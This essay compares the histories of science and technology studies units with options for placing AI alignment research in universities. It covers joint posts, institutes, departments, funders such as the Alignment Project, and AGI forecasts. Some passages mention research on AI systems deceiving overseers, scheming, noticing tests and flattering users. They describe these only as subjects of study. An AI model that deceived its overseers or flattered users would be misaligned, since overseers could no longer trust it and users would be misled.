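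| Own posts | Yes | Yes, some shared | Yes, some shared | No dedicated posts approved by 2016 |
| Own degrees | Master's and doctorate | Doctorate | Bachelor's and doctorate | None; a secondary field for doctoral students |

Scientists asked for the unit at Edinburgh. *Still growing strong* (Williams, 2016) traces it to 1964, when a group that included the geneticist C. H. Waddington and the physicist Peter Higgs wanted to broaden the education of science students. They recruited David Edge, a radio astronomer who was making science programmes for the BBC. *Newsletter no. 29* (2016) from ISSTI, Edinburgh's research network for the subject, describes the three-year course he proposed. The first year would have star lecturers and no examination, and selected students would write a thesis by the third. Edge also argued that the staff had to do research to teach well.

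The Wolfson Foundation paid for the unit's first five years, and then the university took over. Edge hired a sociologist, a philosopher and two historians. They argued that sociologists could explain the content of scientific knowledge as well as its funding and institutions. They also developed what ISSTI calls the symmetry principle, that sociologists should explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way. The unit became famous for this research on scientists, although scientists had created it to teach their students.

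In the late 1990s Edinburgh's STS unit tried to become a department in the Faculty of Science and failed. The university then began merging small units into larger ones, and the unit lost staff and became part of sociology. National research assessments encouraged this move, because the STS scholars did well when they submitted their work to the sociology panel, and good results brought in money.

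The unit's research belonged to social science, but teaching science students still helped pay for its survival. When the university began to track each unit's income, the survey courses for science students proved highly profitable, because the government paid more for science students than for social science students. The unit merged with a technology research centre in 2008, and by 2016 the combined group had more than 40 staff.

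Cornell's programme also began with scientists, three of whom founded it with a philosopher. Its chief architect, the chemist Franklin Long, campaigned for disarmament. The founders wanted students to take more responsibility for how people use science, and they hired Dorothy Nelkin to work on problems they had little time to study themselves. She edited case studies of public disputes over matters such as nuclear waste and air bags. Social scientists at Cornell showed little interest at first.

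Jasanoff arrived at Cornell in 1978 on a half-time postdoctoral post. In an interview in *ST(&)S* (Pickersgill and Jasanoff 2018), she recalls that Cornell gave her tenure in 1987 without putting her in a department. She became director of the programme a year later, and a series of improvised arrangements gave it three senior professors and one junior professor who belonged to no department. The programme therefore had its own faculty lines, which is unusual.

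The National Science Foundation (NSF) then held a competition for graduate training in STS. Cornell lost at first, but an NSF official persuaded a colleague to fund one more award for Cornell, worth about $1 million. The college voted in 1991 to create a department, partly because of this money and partly to resolve the odd position of the programme's professors. The department had the equivalent of about 14 full-time professors, six of whom belonged to it alone. They came from about eight fields, including civil engineering, economics, biology and law.

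According to Jasanoff, the NSF official wanted to train scientists and engineers to think about the social implications of their work. But the new department also absorbed Cornell's programme in the history and philosophy of science and technology, and some of its scholars disliked the political side of STS. The two groups settled on the name "science and technology studies". The people who joined the department influenced its direction at least as much as the grant that helped create it.

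MIT teaches undergraduates and doctoral students quite different kinds of STS. Its programme dates from 1976, according to MIT's *Science, Technology, and Society (STS)* page, and has no independent undergraduate major. Students can instead take a minor or combine STS with a science or engineering degree, according to MIT's *Addressing Real World Questions*. In one year, 508 undergraduates took its courses, and the largest groups were studying electrical engineering and computer science, physics, and mechanical engineering, according to MIT's *Program in Science, Technology, and Society*. Many of these undergraduates may therefore go on to build technology.

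MIT's doctorate in STS, created in 1988, is a joint effort with historians and anthropologists, but STS administers it and awards the degrees. MIT's *Graduate Program* page calls it the first new doctoral programme the faculty had approved in over 20 years. MIT reported 32 students in 2021–22. The unit still calls itself a programme, but MIT lists a department head and professors with titles in STS, so a unit's name evidently doesn't reliably show what powers it has.

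At Harvard, Jasanoff chose the name "science, technology and society" so that scientists and engineers would feel welcome. The programme's weekly talks and public events drew large audiences from across the university, but by 2016 senior administrators had refused its requests for dedicated posts and a doctoral programme. Jasanoff thinks its openness was partly to blame, because so many other groups could claim to study science and society that administrators saw little reason to pay for another. According to her website, the programme did establish a secondary field for doctoral students in 2010, and Harvard Kennedy School has since marked the programme's 20th anniversary. A programme can evidently last for decades without its own faculty posts, but it can't hire replacements for the faculty who run it.

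### Does STS need to be a field of its own?

Jasanoff argues that STS should be a field of its own, with its own training and posts. In the 2018 interview, she describes the opposing view that universities no longer need a separate field because anthropologists, historians and philosophers now study science themselves. On that view, STS was useful when other disciplines ignored science and technology, much as women's studies was useful when they ignored women.

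She has three main replies. The older disciplines centre on other subjects, such as culture or social organisation, and tend not to hire people whose main interest is knowledge. STS is also useful to scientists and engineers in a way that courses scattered across several departments are not. For example, a computer science student may want to understand what a model can and can't represent, but have little interest in a general course on culture. Finally, STS scholars have developed their own methods, such as studying a scientific controversy without assuming which side is right.

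Cornell's first search for a senior STS professor, in 1989, partly supports her claim about hiring. The chair of sociology took part, but the search failed and the sociology department withdrew. When a second search succeeded, the department initially declined to share the appointment. But it agreed to share it years later, and leading American sociology departments have hired graduates of Cornell's STS department.

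Jasanoff admits she may be in a minority even within STS. She also founded or helped found several of the institutions she defends, so her account is partly a defence of her own work. Her best argument is probably about training. An anthropology department can teach someone to study a laboratory, but it may have nobody who can teach the history of earlier laboratory studies or suggest a different method.

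Larger disciplines still influence STS, even though it now has its own departments. *The Intersections between Sociology and STS* reports that sociology and anthropology have come to dominate the field, which began by combining history, philosophy and sociology. STS scholars can also be suspicious of colleagues who work closely with the outside world. Andy Stirling says in an interview (Kattirtzi and Stirling, 2018) that some people in the field don't regard him as a proper STS scholar, perhaps because of his direct involvement in policy. This is one researcher's impression, but it suggests that a field can begin to value distance from the outside world for its own sake.

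### Philip Agre inside an AI laboratory

Philip Agre earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) describes how he tried to criticise AI from inside the field by persuading other researchers that one of their basic ideas was wrong.

Many AI researchers at the time explained purposeful behaviour as planning. Their programs worked out a series of steps towards a goal and then carried them out. Agre doubted that people usually live like this. For a couple of years he wrote detailed notes on his own routines, including small annoyances such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal while he washed the dishes. He concluded that researchers should start with how people deal with familiar surroundings rather than with problem-solving inside the head. He found words for this idea in philosophy and sociology,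 especially the work of Martin Heidegger and Harold Garfinkel.

Agre's colleagues replied that if his approach was better, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. He came to think this was the wrong test. A criticism can show that a method rests on a mistake even if the critic has no better system.

The field's vocabulary made Agre's objection even harder to express. "Planning" had a narrow technical meaning, in which a program builds a set of instructions and follows it, but researchers also used the word for almost any orderly behaviour. When Agre said that people don't plan in the narrow sense, his colleagues thought he was denying that behaviour has any order. If he built a program that worked differently, they could still call its behaviour planning.

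Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, did build such programs. Chapman's Pengi played a video game by responding to what was on the screen instead of following a plan. Researchers widely cited the paper on Pengi, which Agre attributes partly to the US military's growing interest in autonomous battlefield robots. Agre later decided that Pengi repeated an old mistake because it had a view of the game from above and no real location within it. It therefore wasn't the clear alternative he had hoped for.

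The laboratory let Agre ask his question. A private foundation paid for his first five years of graduate study, and he spent many months reading philosophy and literary theory. But a dissertation in AI had to be based on a computer program, so his philosophical argument could not count as the main result. His colleagues had some reason for this rule, since a vague idea shows up quickly when the program based on it fails to run. Agre concedes that his colleagues' early successes made their confidence understandable.

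Alignment researchers also use words that have both a technical and an ordinary meaning. "Sycophancy", for example, has a narrower meaning in the SWAY score than in ordinary speech. If a critic points this out, researchers may ask them to propose a better score. That request is often reasonable, but it doesn't address the objection that no single score could capture flattery. Machine learning conferences now accept position papers, so such a critic has a better chance of publishing than Agre's generation did.

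Agre also criticises people who attack AI from outside. He calls it "essentially destructive" to explain the field's mistakes in the language of philosophy as if that settled the matter, though he was tempted to do so himself. He recommends working out what practical failures a mistaken assumption should cause, then looking for those failures in the research. If they appear, AI researchers have a reason of their own to reconsider the assumption. He calls this a critical technical practice. Masis (2025) explains in *Making AI Philosophical Again* that this practice treats AI as a form of mathematised philosophy, shaped by the metaphors of its time, as well as a branch of engineering.

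Agre's argument is a serious objection to making STS too independent, although he doesn't discuss whether it should have its own departments. Critics who stop building things may lose their influence over people who still do. But the alternative is difficult, because a critical technical practice requires someone to be both a designer and a critic, and by 1997 Agre thought this was probably no longer his own path.

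### STS scholars on AI safety

STS scholars can also study the AI safety community itself. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the community's epistemic culture, the shared practices by which its members produce knowledge and decide what to believe. It traces the origins of three ideas that brought several groups together: existential risk, AI safety, and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources). It then examines how the community develops and spreads these ideas through career advice and online forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

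These activities could easily reinforce one another. Suppose forecasters predict that AI systems will soon be able to deceive their overseers. Career advisers might steer students towards research on deception, and a donor might offer a prize for it. The resulting papers could then make the next forecast sound more certain, even if they all relied on the same assumption. *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast episode, summarises Ahmed's view more bluntly, describing a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility towards China.

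*Contesting AI Safety*, a later critique published by Tech Policy Press, uses the 2024 paper to describe a culture that combines fear of disaster with hope of enormous benefits. It argues that this culture drives much current research and policy.

An account of how an idea spread can't show that the idea is false. The symmetry principle means explaining sceptics' views in the same way, since they also learn them from colleagues, forums and funders. If career advice and prizes help to explain why some researchers fear advanced AI, similar influences may help to explain why others don't. Whether a model can deceive its overseers is a separate question that can only be answered by testing the model.

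Ahmed and colleagues also chose to describe one community in depth rather than examine parallel ones, such as researchers who investigate the harms of present AI systems. Their study can therefore show how the safety community works, but not whether it is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers both mostly co-author papers with their own side, which suggests that safety researchers are not alone in this.

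A paper quoted in Transformer compares studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language research from about fifty years ago. It warns that a small, tight-knit group who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Some language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and rediscover existing methods.

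Safety researchers have explained why they often work outside academic venues, though not in direct reply to Ahmed and colleagues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers a very long time in AI. David Krueger wrote in 2023 that researchers outside academia usually gave him three reasons for not publishing at machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy or didn't want to.

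The need for speed is a fair reason to share early results on a forum, but a less convincing one for avoiding outside reviewers altogether, since a team can post a result immediately and also submit it to a conference. Researchers who already work with everyone they want to talk to are the most likely to miss an objection from outside.

### What distance protects and what it costs

Researchers inside AI companies have the best access to the most capable models, but they may not be free to publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything that might make the company look bad. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work, and that people avoided projects they expected to have trouble publishing. This is one anonymous account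 of one company. Still, a tenured professor in a separate department would have much less to fear from publishing an unwelcome result.

Distance does little harm to some research. Forums, papers and prize announcements are mostly public, so a sociologist does not need access to any model to study how safety researchers come to share a belief. But to find out why a chatbot flatters its users, a sociologist would need to see the company's instructions to its raters, their ratings and the tests the company ran before release. The company could refuse, or demand the right to approve the results.

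Edinburgh's later history suggests that social scientists can keep working with engineers after they leave a science faculty. According to Williams, STS scholars there have worked closely with computer scientists for three decades on making computer systems more dependable and better suited to their users. Others have worked with synthetic biologists, who redesign living things. These scholars did not want to deal only with risk, so they explored with scientists and artists what it means to engineer life. Williams helped lead the group he describes, and he doesn't measure how much these collaborations changed any design. But his account shows that a separate unit can get access to scientists on the same campus when they are willing to give it.

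Alignment researchers would have more trouble getting access, because companies control the most capable models. Even a critic in a computer science department has no right to see a company's private records. So for research on those models, a separate unit may lose less by being outside computer science than STS lost by moving away from laboratories on its own campus.

A separate unit would have a bigger problem if none of its members could build or test an AI system, because engineers could dismiss its criticism as a misunderstanding. It could reduce that risk by hiring people who can run experiments on publicly available models. A critic who thinks that user ratings reward flattery could then train a small model on those ratings and see whether it starts praising bad business plans. If it did, engineers could check the result even if they rejected the philosophy that led to it.

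## Joint appointments, institutes and new departments: control, money and time

A university that wants more alignment research can build a group inside one department, share posts between departments, open an institute or create a new department. The table shows the usual terms of each option, though these vary by university.

| | Group in one department | Joint appointment | Institute | New department |
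|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the faculty line | The department | The home department, or a dean who shares the post out | Its members' departments | The new department |
| Who votes on tenure | The department | The home department or both | Its members' departments | The new department |
| Who admits doctoral students | The department | One or both departments | Its members' departments | The new department |
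| Who pays | The university, plus research grants | The university, sometimes from a central fund | Mostly grants and gifts | The university, partly according to enrolment |
| How it fails | The founder leaves and the department hires in another subject | The two departments want different things | The money ends | It starts too late, or its graduates find no jobs |

### A group inside one department

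The cheapest way to start is for current professors to take up alignment. Two members of Stanford's department of management science and engineering have done this. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. He and Ramesh Johari are also working on a project, led by John Duchi of statistics and electrical engineering, about the data that AI systems need to reflect people's honest preferences.

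Their department is not one of the three candidates, and neither project required a new post. Professors can also work with colleagues elsewhere on campus without a joint appointment.

But the faculty position still belongs to the department, so if Van Roy left, his colleagues could replace him with a specialist in supply chains. Alignment researchers do leave. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, gave up tenure to work on alignment and is now a founder of Resolution, a new nonprofit.

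### Joint appointments

In August 2020, MIT announced 25 new posts that its computing college would share with other departments, according to MIT Climate's *Six strategic areas identified for shared faculty hiring in computing* (2020). It also promised 25 posts in computing itself. Each year's hires fill a mix of these new posts and existing ones, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *New incoming faculty*. The new posts gave departments a reason to take part because they could gain a colleague without giving up an existing post.

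Each holder of a shared position at MIT belongs to an academic department and to one of two computing units, usually electrical engineering and computer science. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Shared faculty* lists one person shared with philosophy and another shared with brain and cognitive sciences, so MIT has already connected all three candidate homes. The philosopher, Brian Hedden, studies how people should form beliefs and make decisions, and has written about algorithmic fairness, according to MIT SHASS's *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025*. Bailey Flanigan, a political scientist with a doctorate in computer science, works on citizens' panels. Dung wants panels of this kind to question alignment researchers' values.

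MIT also shares posts with music, architecture and nuclear engineering. It organised the searches around six broad areas of computing and did not set out to build an alignment group. A university that copied the scheme would have to reserve some of the shared posts for alignment, because departments might otherwise fill them all with people who use computing for something else.

#### Who votes?

Universities have different rules for deciding whether a joint appointee gets tenure. Under Northeastern University's *Tenure and Promotion of Jointly Appointed Faculty*, a case normally follows the primary department's process. William & Mary's *Joint appointment* policy also places tenure in a home department. *Chapter 10A* of the appointment rules for Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences requires both departments to vote on a promotion, however they divide the post. According to MIT's *Promotion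 Tenure Processes* (2010), a case could go forward if at least one department endorsed it.

That MIT report is ten years older than the shared posts. MIT's *3.1 Search, Appointment, and Promotion Process for Faculty* gives schools, departments and the college considerable freedom in their own procedures, so a new appointee should ask which rule applies.

The choice of rule can matter as much as the candidate's record. Suppose each department has a probability *p* of endorsing her, and the two decide independently. Her chances of getting past this stage are

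$$P(\text{both endorse}) = p^2, \qquad P(\text{at least one endorses}) = 1-(1-p)^2$$

If *p* is 70%, she has a 70% chance with a single home department, a 49% chance if she needs both departments, and a 91% chance if she needs only one of the two. In practice, the departments read some of the same letters, so their decisions are not independent and these differences would be smaller. Harvard's rule also doesn't necessarily give each department a veto, because a dean could weigh two conflicting votes.

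The MIT rule suits someone whose work one department understands much better than the other. A computer science department could get a candidate approved even if the psychologists were unsure about the candidate's experiments on people. But the psychologists might then have to accept a permanent colleague they had voted against.

#### How joint appointees fare

Harvard FAS warns that joint appointments may place "additional burdens" on tenure-track professors, and requires departments to consult a central office before proposing one. A joint appointee may have two sets of meetings and two groups of students, and each department may see her as mostly the other's responsibility. University rules like these are only indirect evidence of how joint appointees fare, because they reflect administrators' concerns and don't show how many appointees fail to get tenure. The studies of interdisciplinary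 researchers found lower output and a slow start, which makes the concerns plausible, but many of those researchers had only one department, so the studies don't test the effect of joint appointments.

A written agreement can prevent some of these problems. Harvard requires departments to define the review process and explain it to the candidate when they make the appointment. At Northeastern, any review document that goes to the primary department's chair or dean must go to their counterpart in the other department at the same time. In an example procedure in UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual*, the second department sends its recommendation straight to the dean's office, so the home department can't soften it or leave it out. Under guidelines at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, one unit is responsible for coordinating reviews and resolving conflicts, and deans should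 agree on a single tenure process whenever possible.

The agreement for an alignment post could also cap total teaching and committee work across both departments, but it can't give either department the expertise to judge the other's kind of work.

### An institute

An institute can bring together researchers from several departments without having faculty positions of its own. Stuart Russell was already a professor of computer science at Berkeley when he started the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016, with about $5.6 million from the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The founding group included the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths and computer scientists at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Nobody had to move to another department, and doctoral students could join after a department had admitted them.

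Like Harvard's STS programme, the centre had no power to replace the people it brought together. When Griffiths moved to Princeton in 2018, the centre could not decide what happened to his post at Berkeley. An institute in this position can look for another interested psychologist on campus, or ask the psychology department to hire one.

Grants also tend to be shorter than careers. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes an award that will pay five researchers for two years to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. That is long enough for a good series of experiments but shorter than most doctorates, so a doctoral student who joined such a project would need another source of money to finish the degree.

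An institute's short-term commitments can be an advantage while a field is unsettled. If research on test awareness turned out to be a dead end, the institute could let the project finish and hire different people, while a department that had given someone tenure for that work couldn't replace them.

### A new department and the search for a discipline

Some alignment researchers want a new discipline because they think no existing one suits their subject. In their view, the fields that study human values are too far from engineering, and vice versa. Making alignment a specialism within either kind of field, they argue, would leave researchers with that field's habits.

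One version of this argument treats AI as one case of a much older problem. Governments use property rights to make markets serve people's interests, and courts to settle disputes peacefully. In each case, someone sets rules for a system of intelligent agents, the agents find ways to exploit the rules, and the stated goal only partly matches what people wanted. A department built on this idea could study language models alongside companies and legal systems, and it would still have a subject if today's training methods disappeared. That partly answers Abbott's worry that problem-centred units don't outlast their problems. But a department this broad would compete with economics, law and political science, which already study most of those systems.

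McQuiston (2023), in *Beyond ChatGPT*, interviewed Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had just become head of the AI division at a University of Southern California research institute. Russell also thought no one discipline was enough. He said AI safety involved economics, computer science, public policy, anthropology and more. He compared it to early chemistry, when people threw things together to see what happened, and said the field had no equivalent of the periodic table and few shared methods.

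The comparison can support arguments for or against a department. A department might help the field develop shared methods, as Russell hoped universities would. But it would also have to decide what every student must learn before anyone knew what belonged in the field's equivalent of the periodic table. Russell was considering a research centre, which would not need a fixed curriculum.

The case for a new discipline also depends on how well researchers can divide alignment into problems that people in existing fields know how to study. The UK AI Security Institute has tried to do this with its Alignment Project, and has paid people in many fields to work on the resulting problems.

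### How funders influence placement

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven research areas:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
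- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation (getting a model to reveal what it can do or knows)
- AI control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to)

Nine of the eleven belong mainly to computing or mathematics, and none belongs to philosophy. The institute wrote the agenda as separate questions for each discipline and chose areas that it thought the safety community underrated. It also welcomed other ideas, so a philosopher could apply, but would first have to persuade reviewers that the question belonged in the programme. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* names seven members of the advisory board, including several professors of computing and one of psychology and neural science. None is listed with a post in philosophy.

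UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026. The awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The table shows some of the recipients.

| Recipients | Home | Project |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | A nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio | An AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses and has as few goals of its own as possible |
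| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Economics at Yale and MIT | Rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Physics and applied physics at Stanford | Training methods with more predictable results |
| Ben Van Roy | Management science and engineering at Stanford | A mathematical model of misalignment |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Whether models can tell when they are being tested |

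Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that two of its fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, are among four Canadian researchers with awards. These examples are only some of the 60 projects, and the institute chose three of them to show the fund's range, so they probably look more varied than the whole list. They still show that economists and physicists can win alignment grants without leaving their departments.

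Grants like these reinforce existing placements because they go to people who already have a post and a university to manage the money, and they don't pay for permanent faculty positions. A dean who reads the list of research areas would also see that a new computer scientist or economist is more likely to bring in money than a new philosopher, even if the university needs the philosopher more.

The source of the money raises a question about independence. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million total, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the fund. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says that its money does not influence which projects the fund selects, though this is the company's own assurance. OpenAI also says that it wants outsiders to explore ideas that may matter if today's methods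 stop working, which is work that would suit universities well.

Funding can also disappear before a university has finished hiring. In February 2026 the UK government expected a second round of Alignment Project funding that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Meanwhile, researchers from the team that ran the fund were setting up Resolution and planned to employ 40 to 80 people there within two years.

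Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving calls it the largest AI safety grant it has ever made. If a university endowment of $160 million paid out 4% a year and each professor cost $250,000 a year, it would support roughly 25 professors indefinitely, as many as MIT's whole shared scheme. Students, laboratories and computing would cost extra. Coefficient Giving chose an organisation that could use the money much sooner.

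Donors who endow a professorship risk the university using it for work other than alignment. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety* suspected that universities would take the money, let professors continue their usual work and add "AGI safety" to press releases. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system as capable as people across most tasks.) The commenter thought it safer to fund a particular project by a particular professor. A donor could reduce the risk by paying in stages and asking for an alignment researcher on the search committee, but academic freedom lets the professor change subjects once appointed.

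### An illustrative timeline

Suppose a university approves a new alignment department in 2027. The dates below are an illustration, and they assume that nothing goes badly wrong.

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The university approves the department |
| 2027–2029 | It hires the first professors and designs a doctoral programme |
| 2029 | The first doctoral students arrive |
| 2034 | They graduate, after five years |
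| About 2040 | Those who became professors straight away face their tenure decisions |

A two-year postdoc would move the last date to 2042. The early dates are optimistic too. Cognitive science got its first department seven years after its society first met, and MIT needed about five years to fill 20 of its 25 shared posts, even though departments were ready to take the new hires.

Other arrangements would produce new doctorates only slightly sooner than a new department. A professor with an existing post could take on a student in 2028 who would graduate in 2033, a year before the new department's first students. The larger difference is in when research could begin. That professor could start work in 2027, and an institute could hire postdoctoral researchers as soon as it had money. The Alignment Project had made 60 awards about seven months after its launch.

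How much those years matter depends on how fast AI develops. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, as well as superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), when AGI would arrive. Under its demanding definition, an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If it arrived by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

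On those dates, the first graduates would have 13 to 16 years to work on alignment before AGI, and some could train students. This forecast is a reason to create a new department, or at least permanent posts reserved for alignment. But a median of 2050 leaves a substantial chance that AGI will arrive much earlier, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

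The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts, sees much faster change. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that rate continued from April 2026 to September 2029, the length would grow by a factor of

$$2^{41/4.5} \approx 550 \quad\text{to}\quad 2^{41/4} \approx 1{,}200$$

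If the trend held, a system that could do one day's work at the start could do a project of roughly two to five working years by the time the department's first students arrived. The trend might not hold that long, and completing long tasks is not the same as being AGI. Still, anyone who expects something close to this should favour researchers who can start now, in an existing department or an institute. Joint appointments would help only if the university could recruit established researchers.

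Another commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety* made the same point more bluntly, saying academia might solve alignment in 100 years but "we need it in 10". The post's author replied to such doubts that universities and companies keep making progress even with many mediocre researchers, whereas the alignment community outside them depends on a few exceptional people. That argument is stronger if the slower forecast is right, because steady progress takes time to add up.

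### Would a department still pay off?

Someone who finds the fast forecast more likely can still support a department as insurance in case AGI arrives later. Suppose they put the chance of AGI before 2034 at 60%. In the other 40% of cases, a university that had only made short grants might reach 2040 with no permanent posts or doctoral programme in alignment. A department would be most valuable in those cases, and other institutions would have less reason to prepare for them because their funders want quick results.

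The department may also cost less as insurance than it seems to, because much of a department's budget comes from teaching, and a university could not send that money to a nonprofit instead. Even if advanced AI arrived early, people would still have to decide what it should aim for and check whether it did, and the department could teach them how.

The main drawback of founding an alignment department is the time it would take from research. The people best qualified to found one are also the best qualified to do the research, and they could spend 2027 to 2029 on curriculum committees and faculty hiring. If the fast forecast is right, those would be the most important years of their careers, and a department that took them away from urgent work would be poor insurance.

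A university could lower that cost by starting with joint posts that the dean controls, and by writing into each agreement that the post may later move to an alignment department. The holders could begin research at once, in departments that already have students and courses. If the field kept growing, the university would have the core of a new department, much as Cornell's STS programme had its own professors before it became a department. If alignment faded or changed beyond recognition, the holders would still have a place in their existing departments. Those departments would have to agree to the clause at the start, though, and few chairs like to risk losing a post.
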